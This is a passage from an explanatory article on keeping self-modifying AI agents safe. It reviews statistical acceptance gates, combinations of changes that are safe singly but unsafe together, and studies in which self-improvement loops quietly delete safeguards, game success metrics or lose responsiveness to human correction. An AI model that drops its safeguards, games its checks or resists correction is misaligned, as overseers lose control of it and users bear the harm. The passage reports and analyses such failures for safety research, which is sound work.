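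The shop needs more checked cases if the agent can write its own instructions. If the agent may write any text of up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about $100^{1000}$ possible texts. Producing every pattern of yes-or-no answers to $k$ cases takes $2^k$ different rules, so the capacity is at most about 6,644. This capacity is finite, but by the same formula the shop would need about 66 million checked cases to reduce $\varepsilon_V$ to one point.

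These are worst-case figures, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large models often do far better than such bounds. An agent that exceeds the cap loses its guarantee but may still work well. The guarantee also covers only the error that the designer measures. If the shop counts every rating below five stars as an error, the gate will certify an agent that earns more five-star ratings. An average can hide rare but serious harm. The proof also assumes that the cases come independently from an unchanging source and that the agent can't weaken the gate. Nobody yet has a practical measure of capacity for an agent that changes several of its parts at once.

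### Safe changes can be unsafe together

Even a perfect test of each change on its own would miss what happens when changes combine. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose rule lets an authorised group use certain bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the accounts the group may use. Neither update alone gives Bob access to that account, but the two together do.

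The researchers used existing self-improvement methods, with no attacker involved, to produce updates to the memory, instructions, skills and tools of a Qwen3-32B agent. They tested the updates in pairs, running the agent with neither update, each one alone, and both. They counted a failure only if the agent was unsafe with both updates but safe in the other three conditions. Each update alone also had to leave the agent able to do its task. They then tested sets of three updates, counting only failures where each update alone and every pair had been safe.

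| Test set | Unsafe pairs, out of those safe singly | Unsafe triples, out of those safe singly and in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

These failures show that approving each update separately is not enough, but they don't show how often it fails in deployment, which Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate. The banking cases are 60 variants of one task, calculating a refund, and draw on only 11 updates, so the 22 failures are far from independent. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, some of the failures behind the 1.5% could also be chance, although the researchers looked in each run for evidence that the violation depended on both updates.

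Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. If memory, instructions and tools each hold $n$ items, the number of combinations across them, taking at most one item from each, is

$$3n^2 + n^3$$

Suppose an agent can change three parts of itself, one of which is its memory. If each part holds ten items, there are 1,300 ways to combine two or three items from different parts. With a hundred items in each, there are 1,030,000, and at that size adding one more note to the memory creates another 10,200.

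Retesting the whole agent after each change takes less work, but it finds only the combinations that the test tasks happen to trigger. One such method left six of the 22 banking failures in place. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of which items might interact. When all the items in a mapped combination come into play, a checker examines the agent's next action before it takes effect. This left two of the 22 banking failures and one of the 21 failures on the other two test sets. The checker examined between 20% and 34% of actions and added about 20 to 33 seconds per task. However, it judged safety by the same criteria that the benchmarks used for scoring, and the shop's checker would not have such criteria to work from.

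### Reuse in a new setting

A change that is safe with every other part of the agent can also be unsafe when the agent takes on a new task. Tools and rules depend on assumptions that people often don't write down. In Shao and colleagues' example, the anonymising tool was unsafe for medical records, and more tests on customer records would not have revealed this.

Agents make such mismatches harder to foresee because they choose their steps as they go. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) note that the same agent may take different steps on the same task, and that whether a step is acceptable can depend on what came before it. Reading a database and sending an email may each be harmless, but sending an email outside the organisation after reading confidential records could leak them. An agent that writes its own tools adds steps that its designers never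 considered. Kaptein and colleagues note that in early 2026 most agents deployed in companies could not run code without restriction, so this last problem was still uncommon.

Suppose a courier strike delays thousands of parcels, and a shop's agent learns to refund late deliveries without asking for proof. During the strike, nearly every claim is true. Two months later, the strike is over and many of the claims are false, but the agent still follows the rule. A supervisor could have predicted this only by knowing why the agent had adopted the rule, so the shop should store the circumstances along with the rule.

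It is unclear how much this adds to the risk, because Kaptein and colleagues make a conceptual argument without experiments, and Shao and colleagues did not isolate the effect of reuse in their tests.

### Each change alters the data for the next

The two-gate rule relies on the validation cases resembling future cases, but a deployed agent's own success can change the cases it receives. Say the shop gets 980 honest refund requests a day, from customers who rate the service 4 on average, and 20 unjustified ones, from customers who get their money and rate it 5. The average rating is 4.02. The agent becomes more generous, customers hear about it, and the unjustified requests rise to 100 a day. The average is now 4.09, although honest customers are no happier. If the shop judges the next change by ratings, it will count the extra generosity as an improvement.

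The change may also remove the evidence that would reveal it. If the agent stops asking for photographs of damaged goods, the shop's records no longer show which claims were true, and staff who review them later can't tell good decisions from bad ones. Shao and colleagues' simulated agent collapsed after one well-rated refund, which shows how quickly an agent can act on feedback on its own decision.

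Wang and colleagues say that their guarantees need different statistical tools when the data shift or depend on the agent's earlier choices. Their reasoning is strong, but none of the experiments described so far measures how much this problem worsens predictions for deployed agents. The shop could test this by leaving a random tenth of requests with the original agent and continuing to collect photographs for them. The comparison would still be imperfect because rumours of easy refunds reach all the customers.

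### Does safety depend on what an agent can still learn?

An operator who can't foresee what an agent will become at least needs to be able to correct it afterwards. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) base their account of safety on this need in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, where "epistemic" refers to what the agent can come to know. They call an agent teachable if, after any series of self-changes that its controls permit, it can still take in new human information, such as a correction or a revised rule, and apply it generally.

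An agent could lose its ability to respond to human correction while its behaviour still looked fine. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human correction, but gradually gives less weight to correction. It keeps improving at its task, and people notice the loss only when they try to correct it. An agent might also lose the concepts that a correction relies on, or adopt a rule for accepting changes under which it would reject the correction.

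Wang and colleagues' experiment, which they present as a toy illustration, gives this claim little support. They trained a simple classifier on artificial data, stopping at a fixed limit in one condition and continuing well past it in the other. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. They then applied the same small correction to both, which improved results on new cases by 0.0050 in the first condition and 0.0044 in the second. The reported spread around those improvements was 0.0039 and 0.0033, several times the difference between them. The classifier also didn't choose its own changes; it just trained for longer.

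Results from actual agents are suggestive at best. SE-Agent responded weakly to the warning about its memories, so the correction seems to have failed. But Shao and colleagues did not give the same kind of correction to an unchanged agent, so nobody knows whether self-change had made SE-Agent harder to correct.

Being easy to teach is a safety property only if the agent learns from the right teacher and to the right degree, and the definition leaves both to the designer. The refund agent went wrong because it learned too readily from customers' ratings. The danger of permanently losing the ability to learn is also smaller for an agent whose model weights never change, because restoring its old notes, instructions and tools restores that ability. An agent that retrains its weights needs a saved copy of them for the same protection.

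The paper argues that an agent must behave acceptably now and also remain correctable, which is a weaker claim than its title makes. Correctability is also visible in behaviour, if somebody tests for it. The shop could give the frozen copy and the current agent the same new rule, such as no refunds on opened software, and compare them on 100 fresh requests. If the current agent followed the rule only when a customer used the word "software", and the frozen copy also applied it to opened video games, the shop would have found a loss of correctability that ordinary tests miss.

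### What an operator can predict

Some predictions don't depend on how the agent will behave. If the payment service allows at most $5,000 in refunds a day, and the agent can't alter that limit, the agent can't refund more than $35,000 in a week, however it changes itself. The shop still can't predict which customers will get the money.

Predicting the quality of decisions takes a narrower range of changes. Suppose the agent may no longer write its own instructions and can only choose among 60 combinations of settings that staff have prepared. The shop runs all 60 on the same random sample of 10,000 past requests, for which staff have recorded the right answers. A standard statistical bound then gives the largest likely error in any of the 60 measured error rates, with 95% confidence:

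$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 60 / 0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.02$$

Whichever settings the agent chooses, the shop knows their error rate to within about two percentage points, as long as new requests resemble the sample. The shop could reasonably rely on that figure for the next month of ordinary trading. If it starts selling concert tickets, or customers discover which wording gets a refund, staff will have to draw a new sample.

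## Can a test on every self-change keep an agent safe?

The two-gate rule needs far more checked cases than the refund shop could supply. Other researchers have built acceptance gates that can work with a few dozen cases. These gates are good at rejecting changes that scored well by luck, but they are less able to guarantee safety over a long run because every new proposal adds another chance of error.

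### Keeping whatever scores higher

The simplest gate runs the old and new versions on a fixed set of test cases and keeps the new one if it scores higher. Suppose the shop has 40 past requests for which staff have recorded the right decision. The agent drafts a worthless instruction that changes its results on eight of them, and each change is equally likely to correct a mistake or introduce one. The new version scores higher if at least five of the eight changes are corrections, which happens 36% of the time. An agent that drafted one such instruction every night would adopt two or three a week on average.

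In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tried this gate on three small Qwen2.5 models solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a second model proposed one edit to the instructions. The models' answers varied from run to run, and no large improvement was available, but the gate still accepted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run. When ZayxShawn checked the accepted edits on 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of them brought no gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy over the run and the largest lost none, so many of these edits were useless rather than harmful.

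A higher average can also hide new mistakes. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of items an agent could already solve that it got wrong after an accepted edit. With the simple gate and the model DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 2.5% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but 42.8% on OfficeQA, a test of reasoning for business use. In the shop, a new instruction might lead the agent to correctly pay ten refunds for late parcels that it used to refuse, but also to wrongly start paying nine for opened software. The simple gate would accept this instruction because the average would still rise.

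### Requiring a significant gain

PACE and SAGE both compare the old and new versions case by case. A win is a case that only the new version gets right, and a loss is a case that only the old version gets right. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't count. If the change neither helps nor hurts, wins and losses are equally likely. Five wins and three losses are therefore weak evidence of improvement, because at least five wins in eight would happen by chance 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. A gate that requires a probability below 5% would reject a change with the first result and accept one with the second.

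SAGE also treats a loss as worse than a missed win. It accepts a change with $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses only if all three of these conditions hold:

$$w - \lambda \ell > 0, \qquad \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}\left(w+\ell,\ \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right) \ge w\right] < \alpha, \qquad \frac{\ell}{n_S} \le \tau$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the number of wins needed to make up for one loss. $\mathrm{Bin}$ is the number of heads in $w+\ell$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and $\alpha$ is the highest false-acceptance rate the designer will allow. The old version solved $n_S$ of the cases, and the new one may break at most a share $\tau$ of them. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha$ at 5%, seven wins and one loss pass, because a fair coin lands heads at least seven times in eight tosses only 3.5% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, the coin lands heads with probability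 2/3 and gets at least seven heads about 20% of the time, so the gate rejects the change.

Wang, Xia and colleagues tested SAGE with four models on five benchmarks. Fewer solved items broke under SAGE than under the simple gate in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the other was a tie. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, the breakage rate fell from 42.8% to zero and the final score rose from 32.9 to 45.1. A gate can reach zero by accepting almost nothing, but the higher score suggests that SAGE accepted useful edits. The final score rose by an average of 8.7 points across all 20 combinations, and case-by-case comparison without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points. Each combination has only one score and no margin of error, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

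### Sixty-four worthless proposals

A 5% error rate sounds strict, but it applies to one test. If the refund agent proposes 64 worthless changes, about nine weeks of nightly proposals, and the tests are independent, the chance that the gate accepts at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%.$$

On average, it would accept about three. The actual result may be worse, because the agent keeps drafting changes based on its results on the same 40 requests and can gradually fit itself to them. Wang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE limits the error in each comparison but not across the whole run.

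If the shop knew there would be 64 tests, it could allow each one an error rate of 5% ÷ 64, or about 0.08%. The chance that at least one test gives a wrong result is at most the sum of the individual error rates, so it would stay within 5%. But an agent in continuous use has no final test, so the shop has no total number of tests to divide by.

Repetition also causes trouble within a single test. Checking 40 requests takes time, so staff would like to stop early when the answer looks clear. But if they look at the results after every request and stop as soon as the new version is significantly ahead, they are more likely to stop on a lead that arose by chance, and the error rate rises above 5%.

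### Betting on a change

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter how often someone checks the results or when they stop. PACE does this with imaginary bets. The gate starts with one unit and, on each case where the two versions differ, bets half of its money on the new version. A win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the change is worthless, the bets are fair, so the gate's money stays at one unit on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to one in 20, or 5%.

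PACE accepts the change when its fortune reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$, but with one loss it needs ten wins. If the cases run out first, it rejects the change.

In the experiment with no large improvement available, PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. In another experiment, ZayxShawn put a harmful line in the starting instructions, so removing it was a real improvement. PACE accepted that removal in every run and no other edits. The simple gate accepted about three edits per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain. On the largest model, with three billion parameters, accuracy rose by 74 points with PACE and 54 with the simple gate. That difference is uncertain because the simple gate's results varied widely over only five runs. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

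An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of cases did as well in that experiment, so these results support careful testing more than they support betting. Betting helps mainly when nobody knows in advance how many cases a decision will need. Both kinds of test can miss small gains. When ZayxShawn made the harmful line milder, so that removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 of those points.

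All this evidence comes from small models, edits to instructions, and three to five runs per setting. PACE has the same gap as SAGE. Its 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so in principle it could also accept about three of 64 worthless changes.

### One error budget for an endless run

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, divides a single error budget among tests that may never end. The $k$-th test gets an error rate of

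$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\,\log^2(k+1)}, \qquad Z \approx 3.39$$

where $\delta_0$ is the whole budget and the constant $Z$ makes the shares add up to exactly $\delta_0$, however many tests there are. After each decision the system writes a certificate, a record of the verdict and the budget spent, which people can audit later.

Some of the budget always remains, but the shares soon become tiny. The last column below shows how many wins in a row a betting test like PACE's would need to meet each standard.

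| Test | Share of a 5% budget | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.1% | 9 |
| 2nd | 0.61% | 13 |
| 10th | 0.026% | 21 |
| 64th | 0.0013% | 28 |

By the 64th proposal, the shop's 40 requests would rarely include 28 on which the two versions differ, so the gate would reject nearly every proposal. Sengupta takes the idea of a budget from *SGM* (2025), which proposes it as a statistical alternative to requiring an agent to prove that each change is an improvement. *SGM* demonstrates its method only in a short run with a limited pool of changes.

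A more lenient approach limits the expected share of accepted changes that are false, rather than the chance of accepting any false change. It suits an agent whose mistakes are easy to undo. However, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent learning from past feedback may not meet the independence assumptions behind such methods. One version that ZayxShawn tried missed the planted improvement at its strictest setting.

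Sengupta's gate also tries to allow for changes that alter their own test data, as when a generous refund agent attracts more unjustified claims. It subtracts a penalty from the measured gain:

$$\mathrm{LCB} = \mathrm{CS}^{\text{lower}}_{\delta_k}(R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}}) - \varepsilon\, W_1(R_{\text{new}}, R_{\text{old}}), \qquad \text{accept if } \mathrm{LCB} \ge -t$$

$R_{\text{new}}$ and $R_{\text{old}}$ are the two versions' scores on the same tasks. The first term is the smallest gain still plausible at error rate $\delta_k$. $W_1$ measures how far apart the two sets of scores lie, and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly a change in the agent shifts the data it will encounter. The designer tolerates a small loss, $t$. Suppose the smallest plausible gain is three points and the scores lie five points apart. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, the penalty is $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ points and the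 gate accepts the change. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, the penalty is four points and the gate rejects the change unless the designer tolerates a loss of one point.

The outcome therefore depends on $\varepsilon$, which the designer must choose. Sengupta concedes that nobody can estimate it with a guarantee while the agent is running. The shop would have to guess how fast rumours of easy refunds spread.

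The individual statistical methods have published proofs, but Sengupta does not claim to have proved the whole gate safe. No proof covers the methods in combination when the agent both proposes the changes and shifts the data. The gate may also abstain indefinitely, which keeps the old version in place, because the design puts safety ahead of progress.

The experiments provide little evidence of how well the gate works. Sengupta left it out of the main runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for all the other components together. In its one separate run, the gate accepted no changes. The agent solved 36 of 52 programming problems in that run and 29 in a control run without the gate. Sengupta attributes the difference to luck, since the gate had changed nothing. If luck can explain a seven-problem difference, it could also explain the five-problem gain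 that the full system showed over the same control, again in a single run.

### A gate protects only what its tests measure

Like the two-gate rule, these gates test a change only against the score they are given, so they would accept the early-refund instruction if that score were customers' ratings.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes an agent that adjusted a credit-screening system for deciding which cases to flag. Over 90 runs without a gate, the agent accepted 309 changes that increased the true error. In one group of these runs, the false-alarm rate fell to that of an ideal system, but only because the agent had largely stopped flagging cases. It missed 79.7% of the cases it should have caught. With a gate, the agent made no false acceptances among 144 changes and missed about 1.9% of such cases, the same as the ideal system. Both versions would have appeared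 successful if judged only by their false alarms.

The shop would therefore need a test for unjustified refunds as well as one for ratings. Even that test can miss the loss of one safeguard when another still prevents the same failure, as *Masked Erosion* (2026) found.

### Stricter gates reject more good changes

Suppose the shop adds a test that sorts proposed changes into safe and unsafe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) works out how many safe changes such a test can accept if it must almost never accept an unsafe one. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its central inequality is standard mathematics.

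Let $\delta$ be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts, and let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of safe changes that it accepts. Testing a change produces a result $x$. Safe changes produce that result with probability density $p_+(x)$ and unsafe ones with density $p_-(x)$. If $A$ is the set of results that the gate accepts, then for any $\alpha > 1$, Hölder's inequality gives

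$$\mathrm{TPR} = \int_A \frac{p_+}{p_-}\,p_-\,dx \;\le\; \left(\int \left(\frac{p_+}{p_-}\right)^{\alpha} p_-\,dx\right)^{1/\alpha} \left(\int_A p_-\,dx\right)^{1-1/\alpha} = C\,\delta^{\beta}$$

with $\beta = 1 - 1/\alpha$. The constant $C$ depends only on how the two groups of results overlap. As the designer pushes $\delta$ towards zero, the share of safe changes accepted has to fall towards zero too.

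To keep the overall risk limited over an endless series of tests, the values of $\delta$ must add up to a finite total. Scrivens considers gates whose $\delta$ falls at least as fast as $c/n^p$ at the $n$-th test, with $p$ above 1. The share of safe changes accepted then falls at least as fast as $n^{-p\beta}$. If the overlap allows a $\beta$ large enough that $p\beta$ exceeds 1, these shares also have a finite sum, so the gate will accept only a finite number of safe improvements on average, even if the agent proposes them for ever.

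The loss can be large in a short run. Suppose the test results of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate then accepts

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + 1\right)$$

of the safe changes, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. At $\delta = 5\%$ this is about 26%. If the shop splits the 5% over 64 tests, $\delta$ drops to 0.078% and the gate accepts about 1.5% of safe changes each time. Out of 64 safe changes, the shop would keep about 17 under the first rule and one under the second. At the share that Sengupta's rule leaves for a 64th test, the gate would accept about 0.07%.

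The shop can improve these figures by testing on more cases. If the curves overlap only because of chance variation in the test, nine times as many cases would move them three standard deviations apart, and the gate with the split budget would accept about 44% of safe changes. More cases help much less when many changes are close to the border between safe and unsafe. Scrivens reports separations of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations in three control systems. At that separation, a gate that accepts 5% of unsafe changes accepts only about 6% of safe ones.

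The impossibility result for endless runs has an exception when $\delta$ falls very slowly, for example as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$. The total risk can then stay finite while the number of safe changes accepted grows without limit. Sengupta's spending rule has this form, so the result does not rule it out. But the number of accepted changes still grows slowly. With the curves one standard deviation apart and a total risk budget of 1, which allows one unsafe acceptance on average if every proposal is unsafe, no such gate can accept more than about 87 of a million safe changes.

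### Proof instead of testing

Scrivens contrasts classifiers, which are gates that judge by overlapping evidence, with verifiers, which accept a change only after proving it safe. A verifier accepts no unsafe changes as long as the assumptions of its proof hold, and it may still accept many safe ones. Out of a million changes, the best classifier accepts 87, while a verifier would accept about 500,000 if, as Scrivens assumes, it can prove half of them safe.

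The example in the paper starts from model weights that engineers have already shown to be safe. Let $m$ be how far the model's behaviour can move before it crosses a safety limit, and let $L$ be the most that behaviour can move for each unit of change in the weights. The verifier accepts any new weights that lie less than

$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

from the original ones. Behaviour then moves by less than $L \times m/L = m$ and stays within the limit. All the accepted versions lie in this one small region, so half a million acceptances need not add up to much improvement. To go further, engineers have to establish that a new starting point is safe.

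Scrivens demonstrated the method on GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, changing 147,456 parameters that were added to the model. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes inside the accepted region met this condition, and so did 92 of 100 outside it. Scrivens estimates that the verifier would accept 35% of safe changes.

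The demonstration doesn't establish that the region is safe. Scrivens estimated $L$ by trying 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five, and an untried direction could be worse. The paper's values for $m$ and $L$, 16.31 and 0.168, give a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the size of the original weights. The 50 successes therefore came from a far smaller region than the formula would have accepted. When the bound is calculated from the model's structure instead of estimated, the safe region allows only three or four training steps on GPT-2 and about two on a seven-billion-parameter model.

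This method applies to weights because the distance between old and new weights can be measured, which isn't true of a change to a written instruction, such as adding the word "always". For agents that rewrite their own programs, *SEVerA* (Singh, 2026) attaches a formal contract to each call to the model, and these contracts stay in force when the program around the model changes. The system draws answers until one satisfies the contract. If none does, it uses a fallback that the designers have already verified.

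Mathematics is well suited to this kind of testing because a computer can check a finished proof. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrite their own methods for proving theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A checker that the agents cannot edit verifies each proof. An agent might adopt a worse method and prove fewer theorems, but it can't make a false proof count as a success.

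The shop could use a contract for part of its work. A program can check every answer against the condition "No refund may exceed the price paid", however the agent has changed its instructions. Whether a vase arrived broken depends on facts outside the program, so the shop would still need tests and people to judge those refunds.

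## How can safeguards disappear while every test is passed?

Suppose a stranger gives the refund shop somebody else's order number and asks for the money. Two of the agent's written rules would each prevent this refund. The agent must check that the customer's email address matches the order, and it must send refunds only to the card that paid. The agent then proposes deleting the email check. The test set includes four such strangers, and none of them gets any money because the card rule is still there. The agent also finishes more requests without the email check, so the gate accepts the change. Every test has passed, but the shop now has only one rule protecting it from this kind of fraud.

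In *Masked Erosion*, Hau-Sing So, Daixian Liu and Weicai Long call the deletion of a safeguard masked when another safeguard hides its effect. Masked erosion is the gradual loss of overlapping safeguards through repeated masked deletions.

### Two environments with four safeguards each

So and colleagues used two simulated workplaces. In AppWorld, an agent does tasks in apps such as Gmail and Venmo, with notes that hold the login details. In some trap tasks, the note for the app contains another user's working login, which the agent doesn't need. In OpsSim, the agent clears out-of-date entries from a computer service. The notes in its trap tasks suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. Fixed rules, rather than an AI judge, determine whether the agent has done harm.

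| AppWorld: using another person's login | OpsSim: deleting data still in use |
|---|---|
| AUTH: every note names its owner | SCOPE: touch only entries that the ticket covers |
| VERIFY: use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own | CONFIRM: ask the owner before deleting |
| PROFILE: after logging in, check whose account it is | LEASTPRIV: use administrator rights only after a permission error, and only on a named item |
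| CAUTION: use only the requester's logins | DRYRUN: do a trial run before deleting by pattern |

Each of the four safeguards can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and the researchers measured harm for every one. They call a combination protected if the agent does harm in at most 5% of trap tasks.

### Margin

The margin is the smallest number of further safeguards that can fail before harm exceeds the accepted level:

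$$m(T) = \min\{\,|T \setminus T'| : T' \subseteq T,\ h(T') > \tau\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the set of safeguards in place, $T'$ is what remains after some of them fail, $h(T')$ is the share of trap tasks in which the agent then does harm, and $\tau$ is the accepted level of 5%. The formula gives the smallest loss of safeguards that raises that share above $\tau$.

With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in AppWorld, the agent misused a login in 69.2% of trap runs when it had no safeguards. With only AUTH the rate was zero, and with only VERIFY it was 0.8%, so either is enough alone. CAUTION alone left 16.7%, PROFILE alone left 41.7%, and the two together left 5.8%. The margins follow from these figures:

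- With all four safeguards, the margin is 2. Losing any one leaves AUTH or VERIFY in place, but losing both raises harm to 5.8%.
- With AUTH and VERIFY only, the margin is still 2.
- With VERIFY and CAUTION, it is 1, because losing VERIFY raises harm to 16.7%.
- With CAUTION alone, it is 0, since harm is already too high.

If the 5.8% had been slightly lower, just under 5%, the starting margin would have been 3 instead of 2.

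An ordinary test can't measure margin because it runs the agent with all its remaining safeguards working. After a masked deletion, the agent still does harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, so the chance that a test with four trap tasks detects new harm is at most $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%. In AppWorld, the masked deletions added harm in about 1.6% of trap tasks, so a four-task test would detect it about 6% of the time.

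### Deletions that pass by luck

The researchers ran 411 loops of self-change, most lasting eight rounds. In each round, a gate compared the old and new versions on a fresh batch of tasks, usually 40 with about four traps among them. An accepted version became the starting point for the next round. In 393 loops, 78 in AppWorld and 315 in OpsSim, every proposal deleted one of the remaining safeguards at random. Software engineers use a similar method, called mutation testing, when they break a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail. The planted deletions measure what a gate lets through, but not how often a real agent would try to delete a safeguard. In the other 18 loops, a language model rewrote the text freely to make the agent cheaper to run.

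In AppWorld, deleting a safeguard barely changed how many tasks DeepSeek completed, so chance decided most of the comparisons. The simple gate, which keeps whichever version scores higher, accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. Five of its six loops ended up unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left. When the gate also required the new version to do no worse on either half of the batch, two of six loops ended up unprotected. A significance test accepted 4% of deletions, and none of its loops ended up unprotected.

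These three gates accepted 32 deletions that left the agent protected. None of the 114 trap tasks in the batches for those decisions showed any new harm. The simple gate also failed to improve performance. Its final versions solved 35.8% of fresh ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original.

The significance test only slows the loss of safeguards. The researchers projected that, even with the test, 19% of agents would be unprotected after 64 rounds and 77% after 200 if every round proposed a deletion. An error budget for the whole run reduces that risk but also blocks most small improvements.

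### Deletions that really improve the score

A significance test offers little protection when deleting a safeguard brings a real gain. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps to finish each ticket, and asking the owner or doing a trial run used them up. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100% with none. The significance test left seven of twelve loops unprotected, compared with eleven of twelve for the simple gate. When the agent had four steps and the safeguards barely reduced its performance, the significance test left two of twelve unprotected.

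CONFIRM was the only safeguard that was sufficient on its own for DeepSeek and for two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Yet the significance test accepted its deletion in 15 of the 20 cases where someone would most want to keep it, those in which the full set of safeguards was still in place and success was the only score. The test worked as designed, because the agent did complete more tickets without CONFIRM.

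To control precisely how much CONFIRM lowered the agent's success rate, the researchers gave the agent four steps but had some owners never reply, which left those tickets unfinished. The reductions were 0, 3, 8, 15 and 32 percentage points. With the significance test, none of the six loops lost CONFIRM at 0 or 3 points, one did at 8, all six did at 15, and four did at 32.

### Why did more data make it worse?

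At a cost of 15 points, all six loops stayed protected when the significance test used 20 tasks per batch, and all six lost their protection when it used 40. The strength of the evidence for a change is roughly

$$z = \frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

where $g$ is the average gain per task, $n$ is the number of tasks and $\sigma$ is how much the difference between the versions varies from task to task. If deleting a safeguard brings no gain, a larger batch doesn't make the deletion look better. If it brings a real gain, a larger batch makes the gain easier to detect.

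Suppose, as a simplification, that the old version fails 15% of tasks because an owner doesn't reply, and the new version solves them all. The new version then has only wins, and five are enough to pass. A batch of 20 tasks contains three wins on average and has about a 17% chance of reaching five, while a batch of 40 contains six on average and has about a 74% chance. The larger batch also has more trap tasks, but they make no difference if the gate scores only success.

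The clean split between zero and six was partly luck, since the researchers' simulation had predicted that about two of the six loops with 20-task batches would fail. They also tried batches of 120, and five of six loops failed at each penalty, 3 points and 8 points. Those batches repeated some tasks, and counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances, so these results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact threshold.

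So and colleagues registered 177 predictions like this one in advance, although they had already seen related results for a few. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted. In five others, the effect went in the expected direction but was weaker or stronger than predicted, and in the remaining two, a gate that checked for harm did worse than predicted. The general account still holds, but its numbers would not transfer reliably to another agent.

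### Harm audits don't measure margin

A gate can check for harm as well as success. One gate rejected any change that caused new harm on a trap task in its batch. It detected such harm in 14 of the 18 deletions that left the agent unprotected, but in only 2 of the 29 masked deletions. A stricter gate, which ran 120 extra trap tests on each new version, kept all six AppWorld loops protected, but five of them finished with a margin of 1.

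| Gate (AppWorld, six loops each) | Loops that became unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gate | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Simple gate, rejecting new harm in the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Simple gate with 120 extra trap tests | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Simple gate with removal tests | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significance test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The large audit works well when safeguards don't overlap. In a version of OpsSim where exactly one safeguard blocked each kind of trap, the audit rejected all 23 deletions that the simple gate would have accepted, and every loop kept all its safeguards.

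### A weaker model takes over

The last column of the table comes from running the final versions with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model that an operator might switch to to save money. In one loop, the gate that rejected new harm accepted three deletions in a row, leaving only VERIFY. That agent misused a login in 2.5% of trap runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

To separate lost margin from harm that was already visible, the researchers compared only final versions that were still protected when running on DeepSeek. After the switch to Qwen3-30B, versions from the significance test misused logins in 0.4% of runs, and versions from the other gates did so in 30%. The difference depended on which safeguards were left. AUTH and VERIFY were interchangeable for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B relied mainly on AUTH. It misused logins in 2 of 200 runs with AUTH and at least one other safeguard, 9 of 40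 with AUTH alone, and 89 of 200 without AUTH.

Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so an operator would have little reason to choose it for this work. The same comparison with GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which could do the tasks, gave a gap of 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Strong models also avoid some harms without any written rule. In a simulated retail service, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes it made, even after the instruction to do so was deleted.

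Lost margin therefore matters most when the model needs the rules, several of them overlap, and a later change makes the missing one necessary. Two environments, each with one kind of harm, are too few to show how common this combination is. A safe result with one model and harness also may not carry over to another pairing. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 pairings on 128 cases and found that the models' safety ranking changed markedly between harnesses.

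### GEPA kept the rules and added a conflicting instruction

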